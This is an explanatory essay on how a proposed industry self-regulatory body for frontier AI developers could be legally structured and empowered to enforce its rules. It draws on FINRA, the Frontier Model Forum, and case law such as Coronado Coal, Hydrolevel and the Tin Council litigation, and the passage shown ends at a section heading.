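# Legal form and enforcement powers of a shared self-regulatory body among AI developers

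## The proposed body and why its powers matter

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body through which the firms of an industry write and enforce their own rules. American stockbrokers and lawyers have had such bodies for decades. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning one for frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which made the plan public on 24 September 2026, reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

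Some SROs rest only on their members' agreement, so firms join voluntarily and can usually leave. A supervised SRO gets its powers from a statute, and a government agency can review its rules and penalties. SAFA's planners modeled it on a supervised SRO, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) describes FINRA as an industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so a firm that FINRA bars is out of business. SAFA, as reported, would have FINRA's functions without the statute behind them. Much of what follows is about how much a private body can do without one.

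### Why rivals would want a common rule

Testing a model before release takes time, and the delay can weaken a frontier developer in the next generation of models too. Mark Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and then risks losing the investors whose money buys the computing power for its next model.

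Anthropic is the standard example. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which Thomas calls an industry-leading safety guarantee for new releases. The company said that, with AI advancing so quickly, it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." According to Thomas, OpenAI responded to the same problem by spending less time on pre-release testing.

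Anthropic said openly that what it was willing to promise depended on what its competitors did, and a company in that position has a use for a rule that binds it and its competitors. Thomas goes further and concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice. That seems too strong, because the explanation is Anthropic's own, and any company that gives up a burdensome promise has reason to blame its rivals.

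To see why the rule would need a penalty, suppose two developers each have a model ready and could spend eight more weeks looking for dangerous faults. If both wait, neither gains on the other, but if only one waits, it gives up eight weeks of sales. Each therefore does better by releasing, whatever it expects the other to do, even though both might prefer that both wait. An agreement to wait changes this only if a company would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from the head start.

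This is a simplification, because a developer that feared a disaster, or the lawsuits after one, might wait regardless of its rival. Thomas doubts that lawsuits would be enough of a deterrent, because a company that had caused a catastrophe could not pay for it and so has little reason to consider the full cost in advance. He also wants intervention before release because some of the harms may be irreversible.

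Thomas gives two arguments for having the companies, rather than a government agency, write the rule. The first is that the companies have the necessary knowledge. The details of training data, training methods and safety evaluations are either trade secrets or know-how that exists mainly in the heads of employees, and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who have that know-how. The second is that the companies can revise rules faster. Rules calibrated for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and neither Congress nor the courts work that quickly. These are decent arguments for letting industry experts draft the rules, but weaker ones for letting the industry decide when a member has broken them.

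### From the Frontier Model Forum to the Treasury plan

The companies already had a joint organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, described it as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions" on safety. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a nonprofit with an operating board of member representatives, and it does no lobbying. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas regarded it as an early form of SRO that lacked statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

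His own proposal, which the legal site Lawfare published on 29 April 2026, would have provided all of these. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join the Forum, which the agency would recognize as the industry's SRO. Each member would hold a board seat alongside independent directors, company fees would cover the budget, and the agency would have final authority over rules and enforcement. Thomas gave an example of how penalties would work. If a developer's new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the rules require further tests before release. If the developer releases the model without finishing them, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the Forum fails to act, the agency could sue, provided Congress had given it enforcement powers.

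Google took up the idea in June. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which links to Thomas's article, proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A government agency would supervise this body too. Google pointed to private regulators that write and enforce binding rules under an agency's "ultimate veto", and suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the FARO's supervisor. Developers would publish their own safety frameworks, hire outside auditors to check each year that they had followed them, and attest to their compliance to the FARO before each major release. Tests against common standards would begin once those standards existed.

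Google was much vaguer than Thomas about what would happen to a company that failed. It described a body with power to "identify and enforce" safety measures, but named no penalty. It also wanted companies to have a chance to fix problems before an auditor finalized a report, and the final reports to go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality is sensible, since a report on a model's security flaws is useful to attackers, but it would also take away one of the easiest penalties for a private body to impose, which is publishing what it found.

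On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, brought the idea to a wider public in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for a federally overseen standards body similar to FINRA, funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The body would set benchmarks, and a developer whose model reached them would count as a "Frontier Lab." At first these developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis added that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

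The two stages of that plan need quite different enforcement powers. In the voluntary stage, developers' incentives are prestige and the wish to be seen as responsible. In the mandatory stage, a developer that fails the assessment loses access to the American market, and only a government can impose that penalty on a company that does not consent.

For a few weeks the government seemed interested. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it by 20 July. The story also points to a motive for wanting such a body other than the race on safety. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable its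 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the interventions excessive, and a standing body with published tests would at least be predictable. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's recommendations.

### How the government dropped out

In August the administration circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, according to two people who described the draft to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had stopped by 28 August.

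Accounts of the reason differ slightly, though both could be true. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cited The Information's sources, who blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The same sources said that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. If that is right, SAFA may be more a first step the government asked for than a rejection of supervision, and its founders may still hope for a statute later.

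The talks became public in mid-September. On 14 September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that the three companies had discussed such a body and that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against it. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had started with Hassabis's proposal. Smaller competitors also objected. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, recounts that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who writes them and whose interests they protect.

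That complaint deserves some weight. A body with no power over its members could hardly hurt Cohere, but it would also do little for safety. As its ability to punish effectively grew, it would matter more to outsiders that three large competitors had designed the rules.

### What SAFA would do

The late September reports agree fairly well on SAFA's functions. It would support third-party tests of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, and set the qualifications for independent auditors. It would also spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. 李 describes the aim as a body with more capacity to act than the Frontier Model Forum, possibly one that itself takes part in testing.

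SAFA's working group was still discussing whether SAFA should run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests, but the group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

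Membership was also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most open-source developers, though a developer might be brought in later if one of its models reached the threshold. It is unclear how SAFA could do this, since a company that has never joined a private association has not agreed to its rules.

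Stan noted on 28 September that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The working group's reported discussions dealt more with who might lead the body. Names under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had also approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The organizers had not yet contacted some of the others on the list.

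On 29 September, five days after the SAFA story, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes its four points: companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, give the staff who oversee them enough authority, admit outside assessors, and have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it.

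According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised against a standards body, and the text, as Duball describes it, does not create a common body of any kind. Each company looks after its own compliance. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is harsher. It calls the safeguards sensible but argues that a pledge built on the words "believe" and "should" will not slow anyone down while companies gain more from racing ahead than they would lose from a failure. This is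 the two-developer problem again, now among six signatories that have promised to wait.

As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign in the news that SAFA had launched, adopted a charter or appointed a leader. The latest joint undertaking was another set of pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others had agreed to them. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited AI companies to a meeting in Scotland.

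### The questions a design must answer

Thomas's worked case can be adapted by replacing his supervised body with SAFA. Suppose SAFA is operating, its rules require a set of tests before release, and one member releases a model before finishing them.

SAFA's staff, an outside panel or the members by vote would have to declare this a breach. If SAFA opened with only its three founders, a vote would mean two companies judging their closest competitor, and a court might well ask whether the decision was SAFA's act or theirs. It also matters whom the decision can reach. The member has agreed to the rules, but Meta, Cohere or a Chinese laboratory may not have. If their models stay on sale without the tests, joining has put the member at a disadvantage.

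The penalty has to outweigh the value to the member of the weeks it gained. Thomas could propose suspending the model or imposing a fine enforceable under federal law because he assumed that Congress would authorize these penalties. SAFA's founders would have to rely on a contract, money deposited in advance, or the loss of something members value. Even then, a member may dispute the finding, refuse to pay, keep selling the model, and announce that it is leaving. FINRA can enforce its decisions against a broker who does this because the broker cannot lawfully keep trading. A developer that left SAFA could keep selling its model the next day, unless the founders had already arranged a way to stop it or make it pay.

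## Corporation, association or contract

SAFA could sue a member for releasing a model too early only if it had legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Each of the three founding companies has legal personality, but they do not acquire it as a group merely by cooperating. They could create a legal person in several ways, or do without one.

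The choice of legal form affects what the body can do. A body that tests unreleased models may need its own computers and staff, and it must be able to promise developers that it will keep their secrets. If it uses bonds, meaning money that members deposit in advance and lose if they break the rules, someone has to hold the money. The body should also be able to continue after a founder leaves, since a founder facing a penalty has the most reason to leave.

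### A contract among the developers

The founders could sign a contract that describes the required tests, names a panel to decide whether a developer has skipped them, and sets the sum the developer would owe if it has. The contract would take effect on signature, without registration.

A contract creates no legal person, so a founder or an outside party would have to own the test computers and employ the testers. A bank could hold the bonds in escrow and pay them out on terms set by the contract. Confidentiality would be harder to arrange, because if Google employed the testers, OpenAI would be handing an unreleased model to a competitor's staff. The founders would probably prefer an outside laboratory, which could sign a confidentiality agreement with each of them.

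If a developer broke the rules and refused to pay, each of the other signatories would have to decide whether to sue a competitor in its own name and at its own expense. The contract would also determine what happened when a founder left. A debt from an earlier breach would normally survive, but the agreement would no longer cover one of the two remaining companies' main competitors, and there would be no separate staff or board with an interest in keeping it going.

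The CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website security certificates agree on rules, is one such loose arrangement and has no corporate status. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests that an AI body could start in a similar way. The president would use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry toward national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers would form a "proto-SRO" exempt from antitrust liability, and Congress could give it statutory powers later.

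### Associations at common law

The founders might unintentionally create an unincorporated association, which is a group that agrees to pursue a common purpose without forming a corporation. One model statute defines the nonprofit kind as two or more members "joined by mutual consent for a common, nonprofit purpose." Three developers with a contract to run a shared testing program could well fit that definition.

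Under common law, the rules judges developed case by case, an association had no legal existence apart from its members. The California Law Revision Commission's *Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2000), a staff memorandum on whether to change California's law, lists the problems this caused. An association could not own property, a lawsuit had to name every member, and members could be liable for wrongs they had no control over.

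A SAFA of this kind would have particular trouble collecting a fine. If the association has no legal existence apart from its members, a member that SAFA sued would be both plaintiff and defendant. Associations found ways around such problems, for instance by having trustees hold their property, but these arrangements depend on individuals who may resign or fall out with the members.

States fixed the rules piecemeal. By 2000 a California association could own property and sue in its own name, and a court had allowed a member to sue an association as a separate entity. But California law still limited an association to the property necessary for its "business purposes and objects," and gave it ten years to dispose of anything else it acquired. The commission's staff could not work out what either limit was for and recommended deleting both.

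### The Coronado Coal case

The best-known American decision on suing an association came out of a coal strike. In 1914 Franklin Bache, who managed a group of mines in Arkansas, decided to run them without union labor. Union miners drove out his workers in April, and in July an armed force destroyed the main plant. The receivers of the mining companies sued the United Mine Workers of America, its regional District No. 21, 27 local unions and 65 individuals under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. A jury awarded $200,000, which the trial court tripled under the Act. The unions argued that nobody could sue them as associations because they were unincorporated.

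The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *United Mine Workers v. Coronado Coal* (1922), holding that claimants could sue the unions by name in federal court and collect from their strike funds. Chief Justice William Howard Taft accepted that the common law had treated an association as a partnership, whose creditors had to pursue each member. But the United Mine Workers had about 450,000 members, borrowed from banks, and in Taft's words acted as "a business entity, distinct from its members." The mine owners would have had no remedy if they had to sue hundreds of thousands of miners, each for a share of the strike fund. Taft also relied on the many statutes that already recognized unions, and on a 1901 English decision that had allowed a suit against a railway workers' union.

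Taft described the question as "merely a procedural matter." Members who had joined in the unlawful acts were liable in any case, so the dispute was over whether a claimant could also reach their pooled money. The Court found further support in the Sherman Act. The Act covers "associations" as well as corporations, so SAFA could not escape antitrust law by declining to incorporate.

The unions still won the appeal. District No. 21 had called the strike and paid for it, and the Court found no substantial evidence that the national union had taken part in the violence or approved it. The national union's power to discipline the district did not make it responsible for the district's actions. The mine owners had also failed to prove a conspiracy to restrain interstate commerce. A second Supreme Court decision, in 1925, went against the district. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, the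 case ended in 1927 with a settlement of $27,500, less than a twentieth of the tripled award.

*Coronado Coal* would help someone suing SAFA more than it would help SAFA. The decision governed federal courts, and the Arkansas Supreme Court took the opposite view in another suit against the same union. Under today's federal rules of procedure, an association can always sue or be sued in its own name to enforce a federal right, such as one under antitrust law. For other claims, whether it can do so generally depends on state law. A fine owed under a membership agreement is an ordinary contract debt, so SAFA would need to sue in a state whose law lets an association collect it.

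### The uniform acts

Many states now have such laws. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, produced a Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act in the 1990s and revised it in 2008. Brooks Pierce's *North Carolina Has Rewritten Its Warpy Law of Unincorporated Associations*, a law firm's commentary, credits the first act with clarifying the law on property, lawsuits, and liability in contract and tort. The act did not cover how an association governs itself. A committee of the California State Bar thought this unworkable, because a buyer of an association's land needs to know who has the right to sign. The commission's academic consultant replied that default rules on governance would be very hard to draft and might exclude groups that failed to meet them.

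The Iowa Code's *Revised Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2025) goes further. It makes an association a legal entity distinct from its members and managers, with the same powers as an individual to carry out its purposes. The association lasts forever unless its rules provide otherwise. An Iowa SAFA could therefore buy computers, hire testers, sign confidentiality agreements and hold bonds without filing articles of incorporation, and a founder's departure would not end it.

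An association could also take a member to court. Kentucky adopted its own association act in 2015, and *Kentucky Enacts the Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, by the Kentucky law firm SKO, explains that an association and its members can sue each other. An association there must file a statement to secure limited liability for its members.

These statutes do not cover the whole country. MMWR's *Revised Uniform Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act Provides Clarification for Rules of Conduct*, another law firm's guide, lists five jurisdictions that had adopted the revised act by 2013: Arkansas, Iowa, Nevada, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia. About eight states had adopted the original act. Delaware's statute, as quoted in PocketLaw's *Liability in tort and contract*, treats a nonprofit association as a separate entity for rights and duties in contract and tort.

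SAFA would be an unusual user of this law. The drafters wrote in their introductory note, quoted in Open Textbooks' *Business for Profit* (2016), that they had "small informal associations in mind," groups likely to have no legal advice. Informality could hurt a body that imposes fines. According to HOPB's *Iowa Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*, a guide for neighborhood associations, an Iowa association's rules may be written, oral or implied from five years of established practice. If SAFA had let late tests pass for five years, a member facing its first fine could argue that the rules now allowed them. Written rules would reduce that risk, but a group that hires lawyers to write them has little reason not to incorporate as well.

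### Nonprofit corporations

A nonprofit corporation is a legal person separate from its members, and it may not distribute profits to them. In Delaware the usual form is the nonstock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders. Its organizers create it by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. It can own property, employ people, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and it exists indefinitely unless the certificate sets a limit.

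The English equivalent is the company limited by guarantee. It has no shares, and each member promises to contribute a fixed amount, often £1, if the company is wound up with debts. The founders register it at Companies House, the government's company registry. Under the Companies Act 2006, money a member owes the company under its constitution is a debt to the company, which is convenient for a body that wants to fine its members. A court might still examine whether the fine was lawful and whether the company followed its own procedure.

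A corporation has an advantage over a bare contract in handling secrets, because each developer could give test results to SAFA's own employees, who would owe their duties to SAFA rather than to a competitor. Thomas expects full-time staff who report to an SRO's board to become loyal to the organization, but would also borrow company employees for the committees that draft rules.

### Creation or recognition by statute

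A legislature can create a body directly, as Congress did in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices the auditors of listed companies. The statute made the board a nonprofit corporation that lasts until Congress dissolves it. More often, a statute lets an agency recognize a private organization that already exists or that an industry forms for the purpose. The organization keeps its corporate form and gains powers over companies that may not have wanted to join.

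Thomas also wants such a body to be private because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An SRO's independence would therefore have to come from a nonprofit board whose members the president cannot dismiss. Thomas would let only the board remove its members.

The table compares the forms on the tasks that SAFA would have to perform.

| Form | How it begins | Equipment, bonds, staff and confidentiality | Lawsuits | If a founder leaves |
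|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Signature | A member or outsider must own, hold, employ and sign | Signatories sue one another | The contract's terms decide |
| Association at common law | Agreement, even an informal one | Members or trustees must act for it | In members' names, which makes suing a member awkward | Its rules may let it continue, but disputes over shared assets are possible |
| Association under the revised act | Agreement, in a state with the act | Acts in its own name | In its own name, including against members | Continues unless its rules provide otherwise |
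| Nonprofit corporation | Filing with a state or, in England, Companies House | Acts in its own name | In its own name, including against members | Continues |
| Body created or recognized by statute | Legislation, often followed by an agency's approval | Usually acts in its own name | Usually in its own name, subject to the statute | Continues, and leaving may mean leaving the industry |

### What existing bodies chose

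The Frontier Model Forum is a corporation. When its founders announced it in July 2023, Confino, in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described it as a trade organization that had yet to establish its charter and governance framework. The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists its name as Frontier Model Forum Inc and its legal home as Delaware. It had one class of voting members, each of which could appoint one director.

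The return also shows that the Forum collected $2 million in dues, spent about $1.03 million and finished the year with roughly $1 million in assets. Legal fees took almost a fifth of its spending. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs around $1 million a year, so the Forum's dues would have covered about two engineers for that year. The return covers the Forum's first year, and the Forum did not set out to be a testing laboratory. Still, SAFA could adopt the same legal form and be unable to afford its own tests.

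The New York Stock Exchange was unincorporated for most of its history. It dates from 1792 and incorporated only in 1971, according to *New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2018), a reference entry. In 1869 it joined with a rival, the Open Board of Brokers, through an agreement of consolidation that the SEC Historical Society cites. The association's conduct rules required specialists, members who handled other people's orders as well as trading for themselves, to put customers first. The SEC Historical Society notes that enforcing this remained difficult for years.

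The exchange also gained official status without incorporating. It registered with the SEC as a national securities exchange on 1 October 1934 and formed its nonprofit corporation on 18 February 1971, according to Akarinohon, a site that mirrors Wikipedia. For more than 36 years, it operated as a supervised SRO while still an unincorporated association. Federal securities law allowed this because its definition of an exchange includes unincorporated groups.

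FINRA is a Delaware nonstock corporation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, is a New Jersey nonprofit corporation. Both get their power over companies from federal statutes rather than from their corporate form.

### Tax status and whose interests the body serves

Incorporating as a nonprofit does not by itself exempt an organization from federal income tax. The exemption depends on the organization's purpose, and the two likely categories for SAFA are named after sections of the tax code.

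A 501(c)(6) organization is a business league, officially described as an organization "created for the improvement of business conditions" (ProPublica, *Association For Competitive Technology*). Donors cannot deduct gifts to a league as charity, though companies can usually deduct their dues as a business expense. The Frontier Model Forum and FINRA are both business leagues.

A 501(c)(3) organization has to serve charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. ProPublica's *American Forum*, an entry on a nonprofit in this category, lists "testing for public safety" among them, which sounds much like SAFA's purpose. Donors can generally deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), but not if it qualifies only as a public safety tester. It would be harder for SAFA to meet the requirement that a charity serve public rather than private interests. The tax authorities could object if SAFA's main effect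 were to give three companies a safety certificate that helped them sell their models.

Business league status is meant for bodies that serve an industry, but a league is supposed to improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than provide particular services to individual members. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused the tax exemption to an association of Midas muffler dealers because it served a single brand. SAFA's founders compete with one another, so their case would be much stronger, but running paid tests for each member or shutting out other frontier developers could raise questions about whether SAFA qualifies.

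State corporation law sometimes draws a similar line. MEF (2024), an industry forum, is a California "nonprofit mutual benefit corporation," and its bylaws commit it to operating for the mutual benefit of its members. If SAFA is meant to put public safety ahead of its members' interests, its purpose clause should be different. However, tax status is weak evidence of how strict a body will be. FINRA, which has considerable power over brokers, is in the same tax category as an ordinary trade association.

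### What incorporation changes

An association can punish its members without being a corporation. The United Mine Workers had no corporate charter in 1922, yet Taft described an organization that could discipline its officers, members, districts and local unions. Its authority came from a constitution that its members had accepted, and SAFA's would come from the same kind of agreement. A developer would join on terms that defined a breach, named who would rule on it and set the penalty. SAFA could then expel the developer on its own, and would need a court only if the developer challenged the decision or refused to pay a fine.

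Incorporation would not supply powers missing from those terms. The Forum has been a corporation since 2023, but its stated mandates are to identify best practices, advance safety science and share information. If SAFA's bylaws did not provide for fines, it could not impose them, whatever its legal form. Incorporating in Delaware would also not bind developers that had not joined.

Incorporation would let SAFA hold its money and legal claims securely in its own name. A bank holding a bond, or a laboratory signing a confidentiality agreement, could check that SAFA existed and who was allowed to sign for it. SAFA's legal status would not depend on whether a particular state had adopted one of the uniform acts. A founder that left could not claim a share of the test computers as a co-owner, and SAFA could sue that founder without asking another developer to be the plaintiff. Incorporation also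 protects members more reliably from the body's debts, although they can still be liable for their own actions.

All this makes a penalty easier to collect, but someone still has to decide to collect it. If SAFA copied the Forum's board, a member's own appointee would help decide whether to sue that member. According to 李, The Information's story anonymously quoted a person who had worked with the Forum and doubted that new organizations of this kind necessarily solve the problem. That person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create them to answer public worry about risk.

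Incorporating is cheap and quick, and SAFA's founders will probably do it. The certificate they file in Delaware would be public, but it need not include the penalties. They would more likely be in the bylaws and membership agreements, which SAFA could keep private.

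## Who answers for an act of enforcement

Suppose SAFA orders a member to hold back a new model because the model failed a safety test. The member obeys and loses several weeks of sales. It then learns that the result was wrong and that an engineer on loan from a competitor had run the test. It might sue SAFA, the officers who signed the order, the members who voted for it, or a cloud company that helped keep the model offline.

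The body and its members could each reply that the suspension was somebody else's act. Lawyers call the question of whose act it was attribution, and an act can belong to the body, its members, or both. The answer depends partly on the kind of claim. A claimant suing for breach of contract has to identify who made the promise, while one suing in tort (the law of civil wrongs) or under antitrust law has to identify who caused the harm or agreed to it. Many suspensions on safety grounds would break no law, so nobody would be liable for them.

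### The body and its volunteers

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) is the leading US Supreme Court decision on when a standards body is liable for what its volunteers do. The society (ASME) was a nonprofit with more than 90,000 members, and its volunteers wrote over 400 codes and standards. Its boiler code required a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water fell too low. The code was only advisory, but 46 states had adopted it.

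McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a version with a short time delay and in early 1971 won over a McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied, and worded it to get a negative answer.

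ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin to answer. Because Hardin treated the reply as "unofficial," the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. The reply implied that time delays were dangerous. A full-time ASME employee signed it without checking it and mailed it on ASME stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

Hydrolevel complained, and ASME replied in 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the affair in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. Hydrolevel sued after James's role came out in Senate testimony in 1975. By the time of the trial, it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

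The Court held ASME liable because Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that ASME's own conduct had led outsiders to believe he spoke for it. Hardin had not been trying to help ASME, and ASME argued that it should be liable only for acts that it had approved or that its agents meant for its benefit. Justice Harry Blackmun rejected both limits. A body liable only for acts it had approved would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers. ASME's nonprofit status was no defense either.

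Three justices dissented. Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the organization to ruin. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay $7.5 million, more than half its annual budget, though an appeals court sent the damages back for recalculation. Powell had a point about fairness, since the companies that had misused ASME for their own gain had settled for $725,000 and $75,000, together roughly a tenth of the trial court's award.

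SAFA would run a similar risk with fewer experts to choose from, because few people can test a frontier model and many of them work for the developers or used to. 李 lists Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, among the candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser. Such ties are common among experts and are not evidence of bias. ASCE's *Standards and anti competitive behavior the hydrolevel case* (2011), a civil engineers' account, says it is ethical and valuable for people with conflicts of interest to serve on committees when the resulting document is fair to everyone, but warns that the conflicts can tempt them to slant a standard. If a SAFA tester slanted a finding, SAFA could not disown it after publishing it under its own name.

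An honest mistake would be easier to defend. The Court said the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations," and left open how to treat such rulings. SAFA would therefore want good records of how it reached a finding, and a second reviewer with no tie to a competitor. After the lawsuit, ASME began publishing its answers to technical inquiries, and the extra scrutiny revealed a few that needed correcting.

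### Officers and lent engineers

Blackmun assumed that people like Hardin could also be sued personally. Incorporation does not protect people from liability for wrongs they commit themselves. A SAFA officer who knowingly signed a false finding could be sued alongside SAFA, but a claimant would have a much weaker case against one who signed an honest finding after a proper review.

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 gives unpaid volunteers at charities and certain other nonprofits that serve the public some protection from liability for negligence, but not for willful misconduct. SAFA might not qualify if it were a business league. An engineer on loan to SAFA whose employer still pays their salary may not count as a volunteer either. If the engineer was rigging the test for that employer, the employer would also be a defendant, with far more money to pay damages.

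### Whether members owe the body's debts

SAFA might be unable to pay a large judgment, in which case the claimant would turn to its members. An English case in which the members were governments severely tested the general rule on members' liability for an organization's debts.

The International Tin Council, an organization of 23 states and the European Economic Community, tried to steady the price of tin by trading from a reserve called the buffer stock. Eventually this became so expensive that the governments refused to provide more money. On 24 October 1985 the buffer stock's manager announced that he could no longer meet his commitments, and the London Metal Exchange closed the market the same day, according to the legal publisher i-law. Banks that had lent the Council money and brokers that had traded with it sued the member states.

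The House of Lords, in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989), ruled that the members owed nothing. The creditors had argued that the Council was only a name under which the states traded, because a British order of 1972 gave it "the legal capacities of a body corporate" without actually incorporating it. Lord Templeman answered that nobody needs legislation to trade under a collective name, and that the order had therefore made the Council a legal person distinct from its members.

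The creditors had three fallback arguments:

- **The members stood behind the Council's contracts.** Templeman replied that in England only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the members of a corporation are not parties to its contracts.
- **International law made member states liable for an organization's debts.** He saw no plausible evidence of such a rule, and British courts could not have enforced it without legislation.
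- **The Council had contracted as the members' agent.** The order allowed it to contract on its own account.

Sovereign immunity was not why the member states won. In *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the Court of Appeal had already found that the contracts were commercial and that the states would have had no immunity if the creditors had established their liability. The states still settled in 1990, paying the creditors £182.5 million without admitting liability.

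In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts, completed a set of articles on the responsibility of international organizations. The articles are a useful list of exceptions to the rule that members are not responsible, though they are not a treaty and do not apply to private bodies. An organization is responsible for what its agents do in an official capacity and within its general functions, even if they exceed their instructions, which is quite close to the rule in *Hydrolevel*. A member state does not become responsible merely by taking part in a decision under the organization's rules, but it does if it knowingly helps or directs the organization in a wrongful act, coerces it, uses it to evade one of the state's own obligations, or leads the injured party to rely on the state to pay.

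Separate personality would protect SAFA's members from its unpaid rent, salaries and computer bills, much as it protected the tin states. Members would lose that protection for any debt they guaranteed. Courts also occasionally disregard a corporation's separate personality when its owners have used it for fraud, mixed its finances with their own or left it with hardly any money for the risks it runs, though seldom for lack of money alone.

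The Tin Council's creditors were trying to collect on the Council's contracts. A developer whose model was wrongly suspended could bring a claim against the other members for their own conduct, and the body's separate legal personality does not protect them from such a claim.

### Members who vote for the sanction

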